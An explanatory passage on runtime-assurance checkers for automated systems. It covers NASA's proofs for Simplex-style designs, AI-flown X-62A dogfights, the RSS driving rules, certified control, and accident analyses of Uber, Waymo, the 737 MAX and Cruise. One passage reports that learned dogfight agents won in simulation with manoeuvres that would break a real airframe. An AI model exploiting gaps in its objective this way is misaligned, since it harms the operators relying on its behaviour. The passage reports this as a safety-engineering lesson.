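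Auto GCAS is a version of Simplex, the pattern that the aviation standard ASTM F3269 also uses. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, a paper from NASA by Slagel, White and colleagues, proves that the pattern works in general, using software that checks each step of the proof.

Their proof reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the checker's test passes or the backup controller can already take over safely.
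2. While the main system is in control, the system stays safe, and if the checker's test fails, the backup can still take over safely.
3. Once the backup takes over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The proof uses no information about how the main system works, only limits on what it can physically do. The second condition is the hardest to meet because a real checker takes measurements at intervals and can miss what happens between them.

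Slagel and colleagues demonstrate this with a vehicle that must stop short of a wall. Suppose it starts from rest 100 metres from its stopping limit and can both accelerate and brake at 4 m/s². After five seconds of full acceleration, it has travelled 50 metres and reached 20 m/s, and it needs the remaining 50 metres to stop. The next check must therefore come within five seconds, whatever software is driving. The team discovered the need for such a limit while working on the proof. This is a good reason to do a proof, because a designer could easily write a correct test but run it too seldom.

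*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a second paper by Slagel, White and colleagues, added rules for returning control to the main system and applied the method to drones. In one example, a drone must stay inside a circular area. If it leaves an inner circle, the backup turns it around and flies it to the centre. The band between the inner circle and the outer boundary must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its largest turning radius.

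These proofs are about mathematical models, so they cannot show that a terrain map is accurate or that a real drone turns as tightly as the modeled one. The team says they do not address the many difficulties of installing such a checker in an industrial system.

### Why other aircraft are harder to avoid

The ground is an unusually easy hazard for an automated checker to handle. It doesn't move, and surveyors can map it before the flight. The physics of a diving jet is well understood, and the jet's sensors measure its motion without a learned model to interpret a scene. One recovery, rolling upright and pulling up, works in nearly every case, and pilots already train to do it. The intervention lasts a few seconds and does little harm if the pilot is still able to fly. The rule is narrow, but Lockheed Martin's programme manager describes the program as a set of complex algorithms.

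Another aircraft can turn, climb or speed up after the checker makes its prediction. In the second NASA paper, a drone meets an oncoming aircraft and moves sideways to let it pass. Suppose each flies at up to 20 m/s and they must stay 50 metres apart. The drone checks for danger once a second and can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s². Moving 50 metres sideways takes five seconds, and up to another second may pass before the drone detects the danger. The two aircraft can close 240 metres in those six seconds, so the drone has to start moving when they are 290 metres apart. The proof holds only if the other aircraft stays within the assumed speed limit and flies straight, so it doesn't cover an aircraft that swerves in the same direction as the drone.

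The Air Force's Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System considers nine manoeuvres, while the F-16's ground system needs one. A manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft can also send a low-flying jet into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that prevents both kinds of collision.

Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways of combining checkers. An integrated system can discard any manoeuvre that would avoid one hazard by causing another, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate checkers are easier to verify and upgrade, but something then has to decide which takes priority. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. The aircraft might therefore avoid the ground by leaving its permitted airspace, which may or may not be acceptable.

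### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. From late 2022, the Air Force Test Pilot School and DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it to test AI agents, which were learned models that flew the aircraft. In 2023 the agents flew practice dogfights against F-16s with human pilots.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned from billions of simulated engagements and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a manoeuvre that would have broken a real jet. The developers added structural limits before the live flights, which began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to attacks.

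Two safety pilots flew in the X-62A during the preparatory flights. They switched between agents to compare them but never had to take control from one. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, adds that the safety pilots could disconnect the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that closing speed, they would cover the distance in just over a second, leaving a safety pilot very little time to react to a sudden mistake.

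The flights showed that a learned model can fly a fighter in close combat under careful supervision. They are much weaker evidence that it could do so unsupervised. By the rule of thumb that Bloomfield and Rushby use, 21 flights without a takeover would give only about an even chance of another 21 without one. Even that estimate is too high, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 test flights, so they were not all tests of the same system.

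The safety pilots were not narrow checkers either. A program can compare the load on a wing with a fixed limit, but judging whether a head-on pass is about to go wrong requires understanding what both aircraft are doing. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Test Pilot School, pointed out that air combat is much more complex than avoiding hazards, and that dozens of F-16s and F/A-18s have collided in the air over the past few decades.

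Later tests use learned models for more tasks. In one that Lockheed Martin describes, an agent intercepted a real jet using live data from the X-62A's sensors instead of simulated target data, so perception errors could now affect how it flew. Another project aims to use AI to dodge surface-to-air missiles. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* likens it to Auto GCAS. The purpose is similar, but in this project the AI itself would protect the aircraft, and missiles, unlike terrain, steer towards it.

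### When not to add a checker

A checker adds cost, testing, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise designers to ask first whether they need one. Designers should not add one if a simple controller could do the whole job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the main system, and they may not need one if a failure would not endanger people or the mission.

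That leaves critical tasks that only a complex or learned controller can perform and that conventional testing and analysis cannot certify. Even for these tasks, Hobbs and colleagues expect designers to have some confidence in the main system before they add a checker. Major Ken Endicott, a test director quoted by Naval Aviation News (2026), takes a similar view of a new terrain warning system for the Marine Corps's older Hornets. He says it gives much stronger protection against flying into the ground, but "it doesn't replace disciplined flight planning and conduct."

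## Braking and collision rules in self-driving cars

A self-driving car can obey an exact rule about stopping distance and still hit the car in front, because the rule applies only to cars that its software has detected. The F-16's collision-avoidance system reads the height of the ground from a stored map. No map shows where other road users are, so a self-driving car must detect them with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses). Learned models usually interpret the sensor data.

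### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of exact driving rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* because they thought testing could never settle whether a car's driving decisions were safe. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting again.

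RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and leaves room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present this as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care. They also wanted to avoid rules so cautious that the car would block traffic. RSS does not guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it.

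When one car follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols are:

- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the rear car's response time before it starts to brake
- a, the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b₁, the weakest braking the rear car will then apply
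- b₂, the hardest the front car might brake

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car, which has not yet responded, is still accelerating. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes, reaching 21.5 m/s, and then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

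While the gap is larger than this, the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once the gap is smaller, it has to start braking at b₁ or harder within the response time. The rule marks the edge of a recoverable set, like the one for a diving jet.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses theorem-proving software to show that a rear car that obeys the rule never hits the front car. The proof shows that if both cars braked now, the rear car's stopping point would never be past the front car's. RSS has a similar formula for two cars that meet head-on on a narrow road, where both have to brake. With the same numbers, they would need about 136 metres.

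The formula's values are partly a matter of judgment. If the rear car could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² too, the 43-metre gap would shrink to about 14 metres. If worn tyres limited it to 3 m/s², the gap would grow to about 62 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted the industry to agree on these values with regulators.

### When the software misses the car ahead

To use the formula, a checker needs the perception system to detect the car ahead and measure its distance and speed. Suppose the car ahead has stopped, so v₂ is zero and the required gap is 68 metres. If perception first detects it at 30 metres, the rear car travels 10 metres before it responds and has 20 metres left. Even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the stopped car at about 9 m/s, or 20 mph.

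If perception never detects the stopped car, the checker has no gap to compare with the formula. It approves every command until the car crashes at full speed. The proof still holds because it covers only cars that measure each other correctly.

Strauss and Mitsch also produce monitors that compare a car's measured motion with the motion their model allows. Such a monitor can detect that the front car braked harder than b₂, in which case the proof no longer applies. But it depends on the same measurements, so it cannot detect a car that is missing from them.

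### Three demands on a car's checker

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving a car's checker its own, simpler perception to avoid the main system's mistakes would not work, because the checker has to meet three conflicting demands. It must be verifiable, which means small and simple enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively. It must be tolerant, intervening only when the proposed action is dangerous. And it must be sensitive, preventing collisions, not just making them less severe, across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

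Jackson and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a checker that uses lidar to look for obstacles while it is snowing. Snowflakes near the car reflect the laser, and the checker must handle those reflections.

| How the checker treats reflections from snow | Verifiable | Tolerant | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as obstacles | Yes | No, because it brakes for snow | Yes |
| Removes them with a crude filter | Yes | Yes | No, because it also removes some real obstacles |
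| Removes them with a sophisticated filter | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

Checkers that use cameras have a harder version of this problem, because interpreting an image generally takes a neural network.

Existing safety systems make different compromises. Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to detect that a car in front is dangerously close. It is useful but may brake too late to prevent the collision. A checker that applies RSS with the car's full perception system can be both tolerant and sensitive, but engineers would then have to verify the perception system, and nobody can specify exactly what it should output for every possible scene.

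The conflict reflects the sensors and software available to Jackson and colleagues, who do not prove that it is unavoidable. It becomes milder when the task is easier. A slow shuttle bus needs only a short stretch of clear road to stop, and its passengers would mind a needless stop much less than a lorry driver would mind one by the car ahead on a motorway.

### Making the main system supply the evidence

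Jackson and colleagues instead propose certified control, in which the main system does all the interpretation but must justify each proposed action with a certificate. The certificate contains the action, the sensor readings that support it and, where necessary, a statement of what those readings are supposed to show. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can select readings but cannot invent or alter them.

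In the snow example, the main system proposes to drive on and selects lidar readings from across the lane ahead. Each reading is physical evidence that nothing stood between the sensor and the point where the laser pulse reflected. The checker then makes three comparisons:

- Every reading must come from at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The readings must extend across the full width and height of the lane.
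- The spaces between neighbouring readings must not exceed a set size.

If the certificate passes, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted spaces can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one of the pulses. The main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes, since the remaining readings are usually still dense enough. But if it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out those reflections too, the space between the remaining readings is larger than permitted, and the checker rejects the certificate even though it can't tell snow from a branch.

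Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti to simulate snow and plastic cables to simulate fallen branches. The checker let the car continue through falling confetti when there was enough clear space ahead. When the team altered the main system so that it wrongly filtered out the cables, the checker rejected the system's certificate.

The checker needed 32 lines of code, while the main system needed 2,162, even though it did only basic snow filtering and used no machine learning. The team proved by hand that the checker's code met its specification. They also used an automated solver to confirm that a valid certificate of up to 100 lidar points rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

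Small changes to the certificate made the checker easier to verify. In an early version, the checker had to sort the readings before it could compare neighbours, so Python's built-in sorting function was part of the trusted base. The team moved the sorting to the main system, so the checker now only has to confirm that each reading is in the right place.

The trusted base still includes the lidar unit, the checker, the software that carries out driving commands, and the brakes and steering. The checker also needs the right stopping distance. The model car could not measure its speed accurately enough, so the team assumed it was always travelling at its maximum speed. Locating the lane is a separate problem. The team designed certificates for lane markings but had not verified the code that checks them.

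The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the road is clear. A tall, thin pole can fit between the readings, and so can a low bar, because the lidar scans along fixed horizontal lines that spread apart with distance. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole in the readings, so the car will stop for either. Each certificate describes a single moment, so a child who was outside the lane can be in it a second later. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding rules from RSS to deal with crossing traffic.

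False alarms are also possible. In a white-out, too few readings get through the snow to make a valid certificate. A bug in the main system can produce an invalid certificate for a safe action. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but acknowledge that this is harder to justify when the intervention is itself risky, as it was when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023.

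Certified control also requires a main system that can produce evidence for its decisions that a simple program can check. Some driving systems use a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such a network does not produce a certificate in normal operation, so designers would have to add a way to generate one.

### A simple detector beside the neural network

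Another option is to run a simple obstacle detector in parallel with the neural network and brake if the network misses an obstacle. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a detector that groups lidar readings by their geometry. It can detect an obstacle but not identify it, which is enough for emergency braking because a car should stop for any solid object in its path.

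The detector's main advantage is that engineers can work out when it will succeed. With the lidar settings that Bansal and colleagues used, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if:

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The back of a saloon car, at about 0.75 metres, is tall enough to guarantee detection within 21 metres. A car must be able to stop within that distance, which limits its speed to about 17.7 m/s, or 40 mph, if it brakes at 7.5 m/s² with almost no delay. For an object 30 centimetres tall, the guaranteed range is 9 metres and the maximum speed is about 26 mph.

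At 30 m/s (67 mph), the same car would need 60 metres to stop, and at that distance the guarantee covers only obstacles taller than about 2.2 metres. The detector might well detect a stopped car from there, but nobody has proved that it always will. A lidar unit with more beams would extend the range.

The guarantee also requires the obstacle to be wide enough for the beams to hit it and far enough away to be outside the lidar's blind area, which other sensors have to cover. The air must also be clear enough. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the maximum safe speed falls to about a third of its clear-weather value in haze and a tenth in dense fog. If the air becomes too thick for the guarantee to hold at any useful speed, their design has the main system find a safe place to stop.

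This detector can report a missed obstacle earlier than certified control can, because it does not have to wait for the main system to propose an action. It also works if the main system cannot produce certificates. Its disadvantage is that the checker does some perception itself, so its guarantee is only as good as that simple method. Bansal and colleagues tested the detector and the main system together in a simulator, where they made the main system miss obstacles. They ran both on the same computer and left isolating them for later work.

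### Proofs that allow for sensor errors

A proof about driving can cover imperfect perception if the maximum errors are known. In the 43-metre example, suppose the sensors might overstate the gap by up to 2 metres and the front car's speed by up to 1 m/s. The front car might then be travelling at only 19 m/s and would stop in 22.6 metres instead of 25. Allowing for both errors raises the required gap to about 48 metres. With this larger gap, the original proof still works as long as the errors stay within those limits.

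This method handles imprecise measurements well, but no extra margin makes up for a car that perception misses altogether. Engineers need a different kind of limit for that, such as the distance at which Bansal and colleagues' detector must already have detected an obstacle, or a limit on how often perception misses one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the second route. They want at least two independent subsystems, such as one using cameras and another using radar and lidar, to be able to detect any object. They estimate that engineers could then validate perception to the billion-hour standard with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. If each subsystem makes a dangerous mistake once in 32,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. About 95,000 hours of recordings without such a mistake would show, with 95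 percent confidence, that a subsystem's mistake rate is no higher than that one in 32,000 hours.

The calculation fails if the same conditions are difficult for both subsystems, a problem Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. Darkness that stops a camera from working has little effect on lidar, but heavy rain degrades both. If both subsystems use learned models, an unusual object may also be missing from both sets of training data. A hundred thousand hours of recordings cannot show that shared failures are as rare as the calculation requires.

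### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the software's actions in a 2019 report.

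| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | Detected her by lidar and classified her as "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
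| 1.2 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore repeatedly treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, although she was walking steadily. The sensors had supplied enough information for a car to slow down, but the software's prediction depended on how it classified her.

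Uber had added the one-second delay because its software often identified dangers that did not exist. The delay gave the software time to check the danger, or the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would slow gradually and alert the operator. When the car was 1.2 seconds from hitting Herzberg, it was travelling at about 43 mph, slightly too fast to stop in time at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s². But braking immediately at that limit would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 15 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

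The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it while the self-driving software was in control, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and nobody had worked out which system's braking commands should take priority. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that a simple, independent checker would probably have saved her life.

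The operator was supposed to be the backup, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the delay and arranged for Volvo's braking system to stay on.

Bansal and colleagues reviewed every fatal collision involving automated driving that they could find, and each involved a known or suspected failure to detect that an obstacle existed. They cite mistakes like those Uber's software made as one reason to separate detecting an object from classifying it.

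### Waymo and stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to stay stopped until the signals end. This is one of the clearest traffic rules, but a self-driving car still has to recognise the bus and its signals to follow it. Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have repeatedly broken the rule.

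*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

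Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA that December. The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to clear its path. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions connected with this behaviour.

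These cars had already detected the bus and responded to it, but a prediction then overrode the rule. A narrow checker could have caught the mistake by blocking any move past a bus until the perception system detected that the lights were off and the stop arm was retracted. Waymo achieved a similar effect by changing the software so that staying out of a bus's way no longer took priority over remaining stopped. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

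According to Education Week (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, including some after the recall. Cameras on the buses had recorded them, so the district's evidence did not depend on Waymo's own perception. The district had asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

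The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one of the later incidents, in which a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", although the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

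The checker that would have caught the earlier mistake might not have helped here, because it would also have needed to know whether the bus's signals were on, which the software could not reliably determine. Designers could make the checker keep the car stopped whenever the signals are in doubt. The car would then also wait behind parked buses with their lights off, and someone would eventually have to let it go. Waymo had assigned that decision to a person, who made the wrong one in this case.

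A bus could also transmit its signals by radio, so that a checker could read them without interpreting an image. But this would work only for buses with transmitters, and a checker could not safely allow a car to pass just because it received no signal.

Waymo argues that its overall record is much better than these incidents suggest. *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, by the autonomous-vehicle safety researcher Koopman, quotes a company statement that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Koopman is unimpressed by this defense. Even if the figure is correct, the cars could still be bad at stopping for school buses, because children crossing in front of a bus are a tiny part of the traffic a robotaxi meets.

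Regulators are now investigating whether the remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. That alone does not show that the update made no difference, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the later period was much longer. NHTSA has also kept the total number of incidents confidential.

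Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the violations that followed the software update.

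## When the automatic response causes the harm

An automatic function can cause an accident by intervening when its designers' assumptions do not hold. This happened on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, and in a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in October 2023. In each case, the function worked as designed but acted on incorrect information.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. In some unusual conditions, such as near a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. The FAA (2020) explains that Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

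MCAS was conventional software that followed written rules, not a learned model. Like a checker, it tested a narrow condition and acted when the condition was met. It was not strictly a checker, because its purpose was to improve the aircraft's handling rather than to catch dangerous commands.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a vane on each side of the nose to measure this angle, but MCAS originally used only one of them on each flight. It pushed the nose down if the reading exceeded a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

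MCAS also did not adjust for how far it had already moved the stabiliser. After it had pushed the nose down several times, the pilots might be unable to hold the nose up with the control column alone.

### Two flights with a faulty reading

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left vane, which a repair shop had miscalibrated, read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which draws on preliminary data from both crashes, reports that MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds after the pilots retracted the flaps. The pilots reversed the movement, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed again. Later in the flight, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed.

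A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain noticed the repeated movements and used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew finished the flight adjusting the stabiliser by hand. A crew could survive the fault, but they had to work out what was happening.

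After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to disconnect the motor in this situation and leave it disconnected. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The data suggest that the crew disconnected the motor after MCAS's second push. But they had not fully reversed its earlier nose-down movements, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric nose-up commands, which suggests the motor was connected again. MCAS pushed the nose down five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

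### Why Boeing rated the hazard as "major"

Boeing had rated the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not as "major", below only "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" hazard might make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. The rating determines how reliable the supporting equipment must be, so MCAS had to meet much weaker requirements than a system whose failure Boeing expected to destroy the aircraft.

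Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving, counteract it and, if it continued, follow the standard procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it allowed Boeing to assume a response within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. The pilots were therefore part of the trusted base, although their manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

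Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would but, as the NTSB points out, did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and triggered messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on those flights had to decide which of several alarms to deal with first, whereas the test had given pilots only one problem to diagnose.

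In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. It had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator and kept the same rating.

### What changed before the aircraft returned to service

The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, after a review that took more than 60,000 hours of its staff's time. Boeing had made these changes:

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| A high reading from one vane could activate MCAS | MCAS does not act if the two vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
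| MCAS could push repeatedly while the reading stayed high | MCAS can push only once until the angle of attack returns to a low value |
| Successive pushes could overpower the control column | MCAS stops while the column can still control the aircraft's pitch |
| A message that the vanes disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The message is standard |

Comparing two vanes cannot show which is wrong. It doesn't need to, because tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without MCAS. Without MCAS, the aircraft would not meet the rules on control feel, but losing that feel in conditions pilots rarely encounter is far less dangerous than an unwanted dive. If both vanes fail in the same way, MCAS can still act wrongly, but the other changes limit the damage.

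### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyze the crash and later released the analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A subsystem in the car detected collisions and chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car could stay where it was or pull over to get out of traffic. The published analysis blacks out much of the subsystem's design, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of it was learned.

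The subsystem treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so its response depended on where it located her rather than on whether it recognised her as a pedestrian. It inferred the point of impact from the car's tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. She was so low and close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The subsystem therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, and so chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

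The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location and drove on to find another.

A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement and made one of the front wheels spin. The mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a degraded state, meant for malfunctions, and it slowed to a stop. Koopman (2024) says in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. A simple wheel check limited the harm, although nobody had designed it to detect a trapped person.

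Exponent and Koopman disagree about the car's initial collision with the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by commanding the brakes at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, which was when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the car should have treated the situation as dangerous earlier, because it had been tracking her and its camera had recorded another vehicle hitting her 2.9 seconds before the car did. But Exponent agrees with him that an attentive driver would have noticed the collision and investigated before moving.

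### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems. Cruise updated the collision subsystem and said that the car would have stayed still with the new version. Cruise does not explain in the filing how the update does this.

Cruise estimated that the original defect could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test programme could easily miss such a rare event. But at that rate, a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one about every three and a half months to three years.

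Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any collision it detects. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so soon after a collision because the company had faced heavy criticism when they blocked traffic. Uber's one-second braking delay was also a response to an everyday nuisance and also made a rare emergency worse.

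### Matching authority to evidence

MCAS and Cruise's collision subsystem both had more authority than their evidence justified. MCAS could repeatedly move one of the aircraft's main control surfaces based on a single vane's reading. Cruise's subsystem could make a car drive on after hitting a person, based on a partial view of one leg.

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence should be. Let p be the probability that the situation is the one the function was designed for, B the benefit of acting in that situation, and H the harm of acting in any other. Acting does more good than harm on average only if:

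p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as:

p > H/(B + H)

Suppose driving forward with a person under the car does 1,000 times as much harm as clearing the lane does good. The car should then pull over only if the chance that nobody is underneath is above 99.9 percent. A car that has just hit an unidentified object and can no longer locate it does not have evidence that strong.

MCAS had a similar imbalance. It improved the feel of the controls when it worked correctly, but it could contribute to the loss of the aircraft when it activated wrongly. The high angles of attack it responded to are also rare in normal flying, so, as with any rare hazard, a high reading may well be a false alarm.

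Boeing's changes increased p by checking the second vane and reduced H by limiting MCAS to one restricted push. The limits help even if the evidence is still wrong, so they are a good precaution when designers cannot foresee every sensor failure.

The fallback also has to be safe in the system's actual situation. Pulling over is usually a sensible response to a minor side impact, but not when someone is under the car. The industry calls this kind of stopped state a "minimal risk condition", which can be misleading. Koopman notes that the term means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

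### What predictability can and cannot do

Simple rules do have the advantage of being predictable, while nobody can reliably say what a learned model will do with an unfamiliar input. Investigators could trace the movements of the 737 MAX's stabiliser to a sensor reading and a written rule. Engineers could then change the rule and test the new version against the same failure. When Boeing and the FAA reviewed the wider system, they also found an extremely unlikely computer failure that would have required quick action by the pilots, so Boeing added a monitor that detects the resulting commands and shuts them down.

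But predictability only means that the same input leads to the same action. When one vane falsely read 74.5 degrees, MCAS predictably pushed the nose down. The original rule did not use the other vane's reading, so executing it perfectly could not reveal the error.

Predictability also helps operators only if they know the rule and have time to act on it, and even then they may still be unable to recover safely from what the automatic function has already done. The Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS. By the time of the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had published a procedure, and the crew apparently carried out part of it, but the aircraft was still pulling towards the ground.

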